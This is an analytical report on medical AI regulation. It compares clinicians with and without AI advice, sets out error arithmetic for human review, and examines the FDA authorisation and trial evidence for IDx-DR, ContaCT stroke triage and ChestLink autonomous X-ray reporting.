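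Cited sources are the form of explanation closest to what the exemption requires, since a doctor can read the passage and decide whether it supports the advice. The CORA experiment tested this by having physicians rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they decided whether to revise their own. When CORA was wrong and the physicians had first answered correctly, they kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

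Checking sources was therefore useful, but the physicians often didn't notice when a passage about the right disease and drug lacked the fact needed to answer the question. The numbers are small, however, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the sources. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have called a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

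In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers either, though the estimates were extremely imprecise. None of these experiments tested all the disclosures that the FDA recommends makers provide, such as notices about missing data or about groups in which the algorithm is unreliable. Those disclosures might work better, because they show a doctor when to be suspicious instead of giving reasons to accept an answer.

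### Clinicians with software, and either alone

Clinicians can reject an AI's good advice as well as miss its errors. Four experiments compared clinicians without AI, clinicians with it, and the AI alone. The experiments measured different things, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, general diagnosis | 74% | 76% | About 16 points above the clinicians |
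| *From Tool to Teammate*, general diagnosis | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure was calculated from the published counts. The earliest of the four, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), surprised many people by finding that access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to how well 50 physicians performed, although the model alone did much better than they did. Later trials have found clearer gains. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians with AI performed close enough to the AI alone that the difference could have been due to chance.

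The kidney trial shows most clearly why doctors were less accurate than the software advising them. They fell 20 points short of it, mainly because they didn't take good advice. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and the doctor failed to reach the right answer in 93 of them. Wrong advice did almost no damage.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since revised), found the same pattern in treatment plans. In April 2026 they gave 101 US generalist physicians cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those limited to conventional resources, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model on average, and they often left out appropriate steps that it had suggested. If they had added all of its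 suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either theirs or the model's, so the physicians evidently knew things that the model had missed.

Similar results appear outside medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two. When the person was stronger, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone, but when the AI was stronger, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. A rule that always requires a human reviewer will therefore tend to improve results when the software is weaker than the reviewer and worsen them when it is stronger, at least on tasks like these.

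### Errors among 1,000 patients

Suppose software gives one recommendation for each of 1,000 patients and is wrong 10% of the time. Clinicians review every case and correct 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, leaving 40 that reach patients. If they also overrule 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, they add 45 errors. Review then reduces the number of wrong decisions only slightly, from 100 to 85.

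Suppose the maker improves the software until only 2% of its recommendations are wrong, or 20 in 1,000, and the clinicians behave as before. They correct 12 of the 20 errors, leaving 8, but they also overrule 49 of the 980 correct recommendations. The total is 57 wrong decisions, compared with 20 for the software alone.

| Per 1,000 patients | Software wrong 10% of the time | Software wrong 2% of the time | Rates from the CORA experiment |
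|---|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 100 | 20 | 125 |
| Errors the clinician corrects | 60 | 12 | 42 |
| Errors that reach patients | 40 | 8 | 83 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overruled | 45 | 49 | 91 |
| Total wrong decisions | 85 | 57 | 174 |

If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that clinicians correct and *w* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule, the share of patients with a wrong decision is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. If clinicians correct 60% of errors, they must overrule less than 6.7% of correct outputs for review to reduce errors when the software is wrong 10% of the time, and less than 1.2% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

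The last column counts each dermatology question as a patient. The physicians made 174 errors per 1,000 with CORA and would have made 292 without it. CORA alone would have made 125. "Overruled" includes cases where physicians kept their own wrong answer after seeing CORA's correct one, which account for most of the 91.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests that overruling software is often a mistake in image reading too. Clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the software's in 499 cases. Their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they accepted its advice and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

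The calculation counts every error equally, although some do more harm than others. Review could be worth having even when it raises the total number of errors, if clinicians catch the dangerous ones, such as a missed cancer, and the correct outputs they overrule lead only to an extra test. An evaluation would need to weigh errors by harm to settle this.

### The case for human review

Defenders of human review can fairly object that these experiments are very different from clinical practice. A vignette gives the clinician and the software the same tidy text, whereas a doctor with a patient can ask another question, examine the patient again or remember the last visit. Bentegeac and colleagues, whose trial had the largest gap in favour of AI alone, say that vignettes can't establish whether AI could replace clinicians in practice. They cite a review in which language models outperformed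 humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of the models in that literature are now old, so the percentage is probably out of date, but the effect of realism is a good reason to be cautious about applying vignette results to clinics.

Another problem is how often errors appear in these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the training set, and doctors in the flawed group of the Pakistan trial saw planted errors in half of their cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. It's hard to know whether such experiments overstate or understate how well doctors catch errors. Doctors who see many errors may become suspicious and catch more of them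 than they would in practice, where a long run of good advice can make checking feel pointless. But doctors who use one product for months can learn where it tends to fail, which they can't do in a half-hour experiment.

Most of the errors planted in these experiments were wrong answers, which are visible on the screen. Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the severe errors in AI treatment plans were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. An incomplete plan can look complete, so a doctor has to think of the missing step independently. The experiments may therefore make review look easier than it is.

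The best evidence for keeping clinicians involved is that AI advice improves their unaided decisions much more often than it worsens them. CORA led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time alone and 70.0% after reviewing AI advice, with very few harmful changes. These results support giving doctors the software, but they don't show that the doctors' review makes the software safer, which is the claim that matters for the exemption.

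Training is the most commonly proposed remedy, but the evidence for it is thin. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice, though without an untrained group the trial can't show how much the training helped. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with access to a model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without, according to Bentegeac and colleagues. But all 60 participants had received the training, so the difference reflects the benefit of the model rather than the training.

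Changes to the interface look more promising, though researchers have mostly tested their effect on overall accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who formed their own opinion first. The order that seems better for independent review therefore led to worse decisions. Asking doctors to slow down may not work either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people question their first diagnosis, did not reduce errors among medical students.

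Other proposals have not yet been properly tested. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports Dratsch's suggestions that software should display its confidence and that users should feel accountable for their decisions. Chanda and colleagues want systems to flag weak searches and to indicate whether a source proves an answer or merely covers the same subject. They also suggest an experiment that would present right and wrong answers with supporting sources, sources that only match the topic, contradicting sources, or no sources. This would show whether the appearance of support alone makes doctors more likely to follow an answer, including a wrong one.

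## IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a specialist's review

IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. The clinic acts on the result without an eye specialist looking at the retinal photographs. Retinopathy is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best if it starts early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic do the screening during a visit the patient is already making.

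IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine on April 11, 2018. Its maker, the Iowa company IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore.

### From photograph to referral

A clinic staff member, who needs no previous experience with eye photography, takes two photographs of each eye with a Topcon NW400 retinal camera. One shows the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other shows the macula, which provides sharp central vision. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four photographs to the company's server.

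One algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are clear and show the right parts of the retina. If not, the operator retakes them. In the pivotal trial, operators could make three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make three more.

If the photographs pass, another algorithm looks for disease. It has separate detectors for signs that eye doctors also look for, including bleeding, fatty deposits and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The software combines their findings into one result for the patient. The result is positive if the software finds "more than mild" retinopathy in at least one eye, meaning level 35 or higher on a standard research scale, or swelling of the macula. Below that level, eye doctors recommend only a yearly check.

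The FDA's 2021 clearance of an updated version of IDx-DR lists two disease results and a third output for unusable photographs. Innolitics, a firm that publishes FDA device records, reproduces the clearance.

| Output | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Refer the patient to an eye care professional |
| More than mild retinopathy not detected | Screen the patient again in 12 months |
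| Insufficient image quality | Retest the patient immediately or refer them |

A clinic should not treat an unusable photograph as reassuring. In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients whose photographs failed the quality check had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher share than among the other patients.

IDx-DR is autonomous only in reading the photographs and making the screening decision. The FDA's announcement, quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, described the device as giving a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. People still order the test, check that the patient is eligible, take the photographs, explain the result and arrange the referral. Under the labelling, physicians should also review the results and advise patients, but a primary care doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't tell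 whether the result is right. An eye specialist makes the full diagnosis and chooses any treatment.

A specialist can correct a false alarm before treatment starts, but a missed case may go unnoticed until the next screening, so Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the measure of patient safety.

### The pivotal trial

From January to July 2017, ten US primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial. Abràmoff is an investor in the company and a director, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results and images from IDx until the data were final.

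The operators were existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. After they obtained a result from IDx-DR, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patient's eyes and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Three expert readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center then graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing IDx-DR's result. IDx-DR was judged against these grades, which were based on better photographs than the ones it had analyzed.

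Of the 892 patients who completed the procedures, 40 lacked a full expert grading and another 33 had no usable IDx-DR photographs, which left 819 for the main analysis. IDx-DR gave a disease result for 96.1% of the patients with a full grading, though almost a quarter needed eye drops to get one.

| Measure | Preset target | Observed in the trial | Estimate in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 87.2% |
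| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 90.7% |

The FDA's benefit-risk assessment cites the observed proportions, whereas the paper's main figures come from a statistical model. Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, because they needed more people with retinopathy. This made the patients without retinopathy less typical of those a clinic would screen. The model's correction for this change raised the specificity from 89.5% to 90.7%.

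The FDA's summary describes the 87.2% sensitivity as also corrected for selective recruitment, but according to the paper, the researchers planned no such correction. The small difference from the unadjusted 87.4% (173 out of 198) seems to come from a standard adjustment for small samples, which in effect adds half a patient to both the detected and the missed cases. That gives 173.5 out of 199, or 87.2%.

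The sensitivity target was also less demanding than it looks, because the trial formally tested whether sensitivity was above 75%, not 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 patients who lacked a full grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to novices taking the photographs and partly to the experts having better images. In the laboratory study, the experts had graded the same photographs as the software, so they couldn't see disease that lay outside the frame.

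### Missed cases and unneeded referrals

In the trial, 24% of the analysed patients had more than mild retinopathy. Among the 500 recruited before or outside the search for high-risk patients, the share was 19%, and in a later trial of a rival system it was 12%. The table shows the expected errors at each level, using the trial's observed rates for 24% and the paper's estimates for 19% and 12%.

| Per 1,000 patients who get a result | 24% have the disease | 19% have it | 12% have it |
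|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 31 | 25 | 15 |
| Unneeded referrals | 79 | 75 | 82 |
| Share of referred patients who have the disease | 73% | 69% | 56% |

Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less dangerous ones. It flagged every patient at level 43 or higher on the scale, but it missed four of the 51 patients whose photographs or scans showed vision-threatening disease, or about 5 per 1,000 patients screened.

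The trial had no group in which an ophthalmologist checked IDx-DR's results, so it can't show how many of the missed cases a specialist would have caught. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% on the same scale. Those studies had different patients, and an ophthalmologist with good photographs might do better.

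A closer comparison is a national programme in Thailand, where a different AI system screened 7,651 patients for vision-threatening retinopathy at nine primary care sites. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review, reports that the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, and performed about as well as retina specialists who reread the photographs. If IDx-DR also performs about as well as specialists, the value of specialist review would depend on how often IDx-DR and the specialist make the same errors.

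### What the FDA authorised

IDx submitted its De Novo request on January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later. The agency put the system in class II under a new device type, "retinal diagnostic software device". The decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to prescription use with the Topcon NW400 in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

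The labelling also restricts IDx-DR to stable patients without visual symptoms. The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and anyone who had received laser treatment or injections for retinal disease. These patients need a specialist anyway, and the trial provides no evidence of how well IDx-DR would work for them.

The FDA attached six special controls, which also apply to later devices of the same type:

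- Documentation of the software, including the algorithm, the effect of camera hardware, cybersecurity, and how the system handles the failure of any component.
- Clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use, and on how much results vary between operators and between cameras.
- A training programme on taking and processing good photographs.
- A test of whether the training works.
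- A protocol defining how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- Labelling that reports the clinical results, explains what can spoil a photograph, and warns that the device provides only a screening diagnosis.

To test how much results varied, IDx had 24 patients each go through the whole procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras of the same model. Twenty-three got the same result every time their photographs were usable, and the other got one result in ten that differed from the rest.

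Several of these requirements, along with the system's design, do work that a specialist would otherwise do.

| What a specialist would do | What IDx-DR has instead |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a photograph is good enough to read | An automatic quality check, repeat attempts, and referral if they fail |
| Allow for differences between cameras and photographers | One named camera, a fixed procedure and operator training |
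| Recognise retinopathy | Detectors for its known signs, tested against expert readers |
| Recognise patients who need a different examination | Limits on who is eligible |
| Notice other eye diseases | Warnings that the system does not look for them |

IDx-DR is weakest as a substitute for a specialist's review when a patient has an eye disease other than diabetic retinopathy. Eleven of the analysed patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 patients with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The system was not designed to detect either disease, but an ophthalmologist reading the photographs for retinopathy might have mentioned these signs. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 patients had some form of glaucoma and would have gone without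 a referral.

The FDA accepted the risk of missed retinopathy mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening could still find it, and because the agency expected some patients to have a regular eye exam in the meantime. That expectation is doubtful, since IDx-DR is meant for people who often skip regular exams. Slow progression is a stronger reason, provided that patients come back for screening.

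### What autonomy added to the evidence

Because IDx-DR analyses images, it would have been a device even if an ophthalmologist had checked every photograph. Its autonomy could affect only the amount and kind of evidence the FDA wanted.

It is hard to establish how much the absence of specialist review affected the FDA's requirements. The special controls don't mention autonomy, and the FDA's definition of the device type covers software that evaluates eye images "for diagnostic screening" but doesn't specify who acts on the result. The decision summary doesn't identify any requirement that the FDA would have dropped if a specialist had been involved. There is also no assistive version of IDx-DR whose evidence could be compared.

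The trial's main endpoints were the sensitivity and specificity of the software alone, probably because the software works autonomously. If an ophthalmologist made the final decision, the ophthalmologist's accuracy when using the software would matter more. Autonomy also makes the share of unusable photographs more important, since no specialist is there to interpret a poor one.

Other requirements seem to follow from the setting. An ophthalmologist who read the photographs remotely would still depend on novice operators in a primary care clinic to take them, so the training programme and the tests of different operators would be just as useful. Any device that runs on a remote server needs cybersecurity, whoever reads its output.

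The trial gave clinics that buy IDx-DR an error rate measured in the setting where they will use it, which makers of non-device clinical decision support software do not have to produce.

### The systems that followed

Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists seven more FDA decisions for this device type up to July 2026, all 510(k) clearances. Two were for updates to IDx-DR. The other five were for three newer products: Eyenuk's EyeArt, AEYE Health's AEYE-DS, and iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR.

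The EyeArt figures below come from a review, *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*. The AEYE-DS figures come from *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), a paper by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, including company staff. Innolitics also reproduces the FDA's summary for iPredict-DR.

| System | FDA decision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients with usable photographs |
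|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | April 2018 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 96.1% |
| EyeArt | August 2020 | 96% | 88% | 97% |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera | November 2022 | 93% | 91% | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera (two studies) | April 2024 | 92% and 93% | 94% and 89% | 99% in both |
| iPredict-DR | July 2026 | 85.6% | 91.8% | 99.1% |

These were separate trials with different patients, so small differences between the rows mean little. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues argue that AEYE-DS is more sensitive than IDx-DR, but their desktop trial included only 57 people with the disease, of whom the software found 53. The confidence interval for its sensitivity, 83% to 97%, overlaps with IDx-DR's.

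EyeArt can also report whether the disease threatens the patient's vision. Newer systems have made the procedure easier. AEYE-DS needs one photograph of each eye instead of two, and about nine in ten of its trial patients needed no eye drops. The labelling for iPredict-DR calls for at most half an hour of training, compared with the four hours given to operators in the IDx-DR trial.

The newcomers still needed clinical trials under the 510(k) route, even though IDx-DR had already established the device type. The special controls require clinical data on accuracy, and each of the three companies tested its product on hundreds of patients. iHealthScreen, which named IDx-DR as its predicate, enrolled 886 people. Digital Diagnostics supplied no new clinical data for its 2021 update, which mainly added on-screen instructions and made other changes to the interface.

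Adding a new camera can also mean running new trials. AEYE Health already had clearance for its software with a desktop camera when it sought permission to add the handheld Optomed Aurora. It supported the request with two studies, of 317 and 362 patients, in which novices took the photographs (FDA, 2024). Only 68% of the patients flagged in one study and 53% in the other had more than mild retinopathy, partly because only about 12% of all the patients had it.

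### Results outside the pivotal trials

The high share of usable photographs in the IDx-DR trial depended on repeat attempts and eye drops. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026), Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues tested the system without either at a German diabetes hospital. Only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) got a result. Staff could not obtain photographs of 92 patients, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 228. Small pupils were a major cause, and failures were also more common in older patients and those with cataracts. With practice, a medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

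The version used in Germany sorts patients into four grades of disease. Among patients for whom it gave a result, it overstated the severity in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%, compared with an ophthalmologist's examination. Some of these errors would not matter in the United States, where patients with no retinopathy and those with mild retinopathy get the same result. The patients were in hospital, some already had advanced eye disease, and staff used a different camera for some of them, so the study tested the system under harder conditions than those of the FDA-authorised use.

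A primary care deployment did much better. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that 93.6% of screenings succeeded, although only 1.56% of patients needed eye drops. The clinics referred 27.2% of patients to ophthalmology, so a large screening programme needs enough specialists to see the patients it refers.

Screening prevents blindness only if patients who need treatment get it. The best evidence on this comes from ACCESS, a randomised trial by Wolf, Channa and colleagues, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024). All the young people offered an AI exam during a diabetes visit completed it, while only 22% of those given a conventional referral and education completed an eye exam. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye care provider, compared with 22%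 of the control group, who had no abnormal result to prompt them. The trial involved young people, whereas the FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR is for adults.

Speed seems to be part of the benefit. In a trial in Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who got an AI-supported result immediately attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a person to grade their photographs. Slow human grading can therefore reduce the number of patients treated, even when every grade is correct.

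But some of the gain may come from having a camera in the clinic. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes a US programme in which IDx-DR assisted human graders. In that programme, 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months, compared with 12% in the control group. Patients were not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

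*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports a Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 adults referred by clinics after either a doctor's decision or an AI result. AI screening was associated with more African American patients reaching specialist care. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and one of them, Abràmoff, has a financial interest in the system.

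None of these studies of follow-up shows how many people with a negative result had the disease. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a programme abroad in which people review a random 10% of negative cases. Checking such a sample would let a clinic estimate its missed cases without delaying anyone's result.

Autonomous exams account for less than 0.1% of US retinopathy screenings, according to Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, even though a payment code has existed since 2021. They blame the older systems' accuracy, slow procedures and need for eye drops, an explanation that favours their own product. Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics* describes a randomised trial under way in US safety-net clinics, which is testing whether autonomous screening finds more disease and gets more patients to their referral appointments.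 The trial is recruiting people who have gone at least 11 months without an eye screening.

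## Radiology software: triage in the United States, autonomous reports in Europe

IDx-DR works in clinics where nobody on site can read a retinal photograph. Hospitals have radiologists, but often too few, and software makers have offered two kinds of help. Triage software picks out scans that look urgent and alerts a doctor, but a radiologist still reads every scan. Autonomous reporting software issues the report on some scans without a radiologist looking at them. The FDA has cleared many triage products. The best-known autonomous product, ChestLink, reports normal chest X-rays in Europe.

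Triage software and autonomous reporting software both analyse images, so both are devices in the United States, but a radiologist's review can affect what evidence the maker needs and how many software mistakes are acceptable.

### A stroke alert that runs alongside the radiologist

The first triage product was Viz.ai's ContaCT. It looks for strokes caused by a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, in which brain tissue dies while the patient waits for treatment. Normally a radiologist reads the patient's CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the blood vessels, and then phones a specialist. ContaCT receives the scan at the same time as the radiologist, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If that length is below a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres, the software sends an alert to the specialist's phone.

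The specialist can preview the images on the phone, but the FDA said in its announcement that the specialist must still review them on a clinical workstation. Meanwhile, the radiologist reads the scan as usual.

The FDA granted Viz.ai's De Novo request on February 13, 2018, two months before it authorised IDx-DR, and created a new device type. The order that defines it, the FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020), sets three limits:

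- The software does not mark or highlight any part of the image, or direct the user to a particular place in it.
- It does not remove cases from the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist.
- It runs in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for every patient.

The FDA's product code for the type adds that the software gives no information from its analysis beyond the triage or notification itself.

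These limits are almost the reverse of the independent-review criterion. Non-device CDS must show clinicians the basis for its advice, but triage software is not allowed to point out the artery that triggered its alert. The difference makes sense if clinicians are meant to read the whole scan afresh rather than check the software's reasoning, because a mark might draw their attention away from the rest of the image.

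The special controls require the maker to describe the software's algorithms, test its standalone accuracy, and show that it provides effective triage, for instance by shortening the time until a clinician reviews an urgent scan. The test cases must include enough patients from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. The labelling must include the results and describe situations in which the software may fail.

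### The evidence for ContaCT

Viz.ai ran ContaCT on 300 past scans from two US sites. Neuroradiologists had identified a blockage in about half of the scans. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, gives a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. The study could exclude scans with technical faults, such as missing slices or badly timed dye.

In practice far fewer than half of the scans would show a blockage. If 100 in every 1,000 did, software with the same accuracy would flag 88 of them, miss 12, and raise about 94 false alarms, so roughly half of its alerts would be wrong. A radiologist would still read the 12 scans it missed at the usual time, and a specialist would spend a few minutes on each false alarm. The FDA concluded that the device had no major risks because it operates in parallel with normal care.

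To show that the alerts saved time, Viz.ai looked for radiology reports that recorded when the radiologist had notified a specialist. It found 85, of which 44 were for blockages that ContaCT had also flagged.

| Time from scan to notification (44 patients) | Radiologist | ContaCT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.7 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Median | 51.5 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

ContaCT was faster in 42 of the 44 cases. The comparison excluded the blockages ContaCT missed, for which it would have saved no time. The FDA acknowledged that this might bias the result but judged the difference too large for the bias to matter.

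The evidence that faster notification leads to faster treatment is weaker. The study timed ContaCT until it sent a message, which a specialist might not open at once, but timed the radiologist until the specialist had been told. The FDA cited research suggesting that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life. If treatment began the full 51 minutes sooner, patients would gain an average of about seven months. But the ContaCT study didn't measure when treatment began or how patients fared.

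Viz.ai also did not test whether doctors made better decisions with ContaCT. According to the decision summary, this was because the notification is the device's only diagnostic output.

### Why diagnostic software faces a different test

The FDA has separate device types for software that helps a radiologist interpret a scan. Makers of this software generally have to show that it improves its users' performance, usually through a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same scans with and without it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) calls these requirements "improved reader performance" and "improved assisted-read detection/diagnosis".

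| Type of software | What it does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Flags a scan for earlier review | The software's own accuracy, and effective triage |
| Detection | Marks possible abnormalities on the image | Better performance by readers |
| Diagnosis | Scores a suspicious finding that the user has picked out | Better performance by readers |
| Detection and diagnosis | Both of the above | Better performance by readers |

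IDx-DR, which works without a specialist, was tested by itself, like triage software. So the FDA tests clinician and software together mainly when the software offers an opinion for the clinician to weigh. This approach is reasonable, but it assumes an alert doesn't affect how doctors read the scan. A specialist who gets a stroke alert knows what the software suspects, and a radiologist who sees no alert may feel reassured. The FDA lists the use of triage results for diagnosis among the risks of the device type, but it relies on design testing and labelling to control that risk rather than an experiment with radiologists.

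The College suggested that reader studies might matter less if the FDA limited the software to people qualified to interpret scans unaided. The makers could then rely on the software's own accuracy. The mammogram experiment described earlier is a reason to doubt this, since the radiologists in it still followed many wrong suggestions.

The FDA has also expressed doubts about clinician review. In April 2026 it refused a petition from the radiology AI company Harrison.ai, which had argued that radiologists readily detect changes in how such software performs. AuntMinnie reports that the agency replied that a patient's true condition may not be known before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency added that, for one type of radiology software, every submission it cleared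 over several years had first been put on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results.

Triage software has expanded beyond detecting a single emergency. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, describes a product that covers conditions as different as a perforated bowel and a fractured tailbone. A radiologist still has to read each scan.

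### How ChestLink picks out normal X-rays

ChestLink writes reports for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read all the others, so the software doesn't need to identify every disease correctly.

Oxipit, the Lithuanian company that develops ChestLink, says a deployment starts with an analysis of the clinic's past films and reports, sometimes covering a couple of years, to show what share of the normal films ChestLink could have reported with high confidence. Oxipit says the software can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

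In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on past films from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had judged 1,100 of the films abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink recognised 99.1% of the abnormal films, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, so it would have wrongly cleared about 10. The original hospital reports had missed far more of the abnormal films.

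Because of that caution, ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 28%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. ContaCT, by contrast, missed 12% of blockages but correctly raised no alert for about 90% of patients without one. The tasks are too different to compare accuracy directly, but each design suits its setting. A radiologist will read the scans that triage software misses, whereas an X-ray that ChestLink has cleared may get no further review.

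The 120 films were 7.8% of the total, well below Oxipit's range, because most of these hospital patients had something abnormal on their X-ray. In preventive screening, most films are normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of the evidence, puts the share of films with disease at 1% to 20%. If ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal films there too, it would report between 22% and 28% of all films.

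### Error rates depend on which films you count

Larger studies have compared software with routine radiology reports. Sonam Vadera and colleagues ran ChestLink on 82,761 X-rays in the UK, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long silent trial of a rival product, Annalise CXR, at five British hospital sites. The software analysed new X-rays as they came in but did not affect anyone's care. A second Danish study, described by RSNA, tested software at several levels of caution on 1,961 X-rays.

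| Study | Normal films correctly cleared | As a share of all films | Errors among cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, ChestLink | 28% | 7.8% | About 10 abnormal films |
| Vadera and colleagues, ChestLink | 26.5% | 11.9% | 15 clinically significant |
| Storey and colleagues, Annalise | 35% | 18.5% | 31 clinically significant |
| Second Danish study | 24.5% to 52.7% | 9% to 20% | At most 2% of abnormal films |

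Storey and colleagues put the rate of clinically significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 in 63,083 films. That total includes the 80% of films that the software classified as abnormal, which a radiologist would have read. Among the films the software cleared, the rate is 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400. The same calculation for ChestLink in the UK gives roughly one in 700.

Even these rates may be too low, because in both British studies the researchers looked for errors only where the software disagreed with the original report. A tumour that both had missed would have counted as a correct result. Some other apparent errors were caused by the program that sorted the written reports, and Storey and colleagues excluded 412 cases that it had mislabelled.

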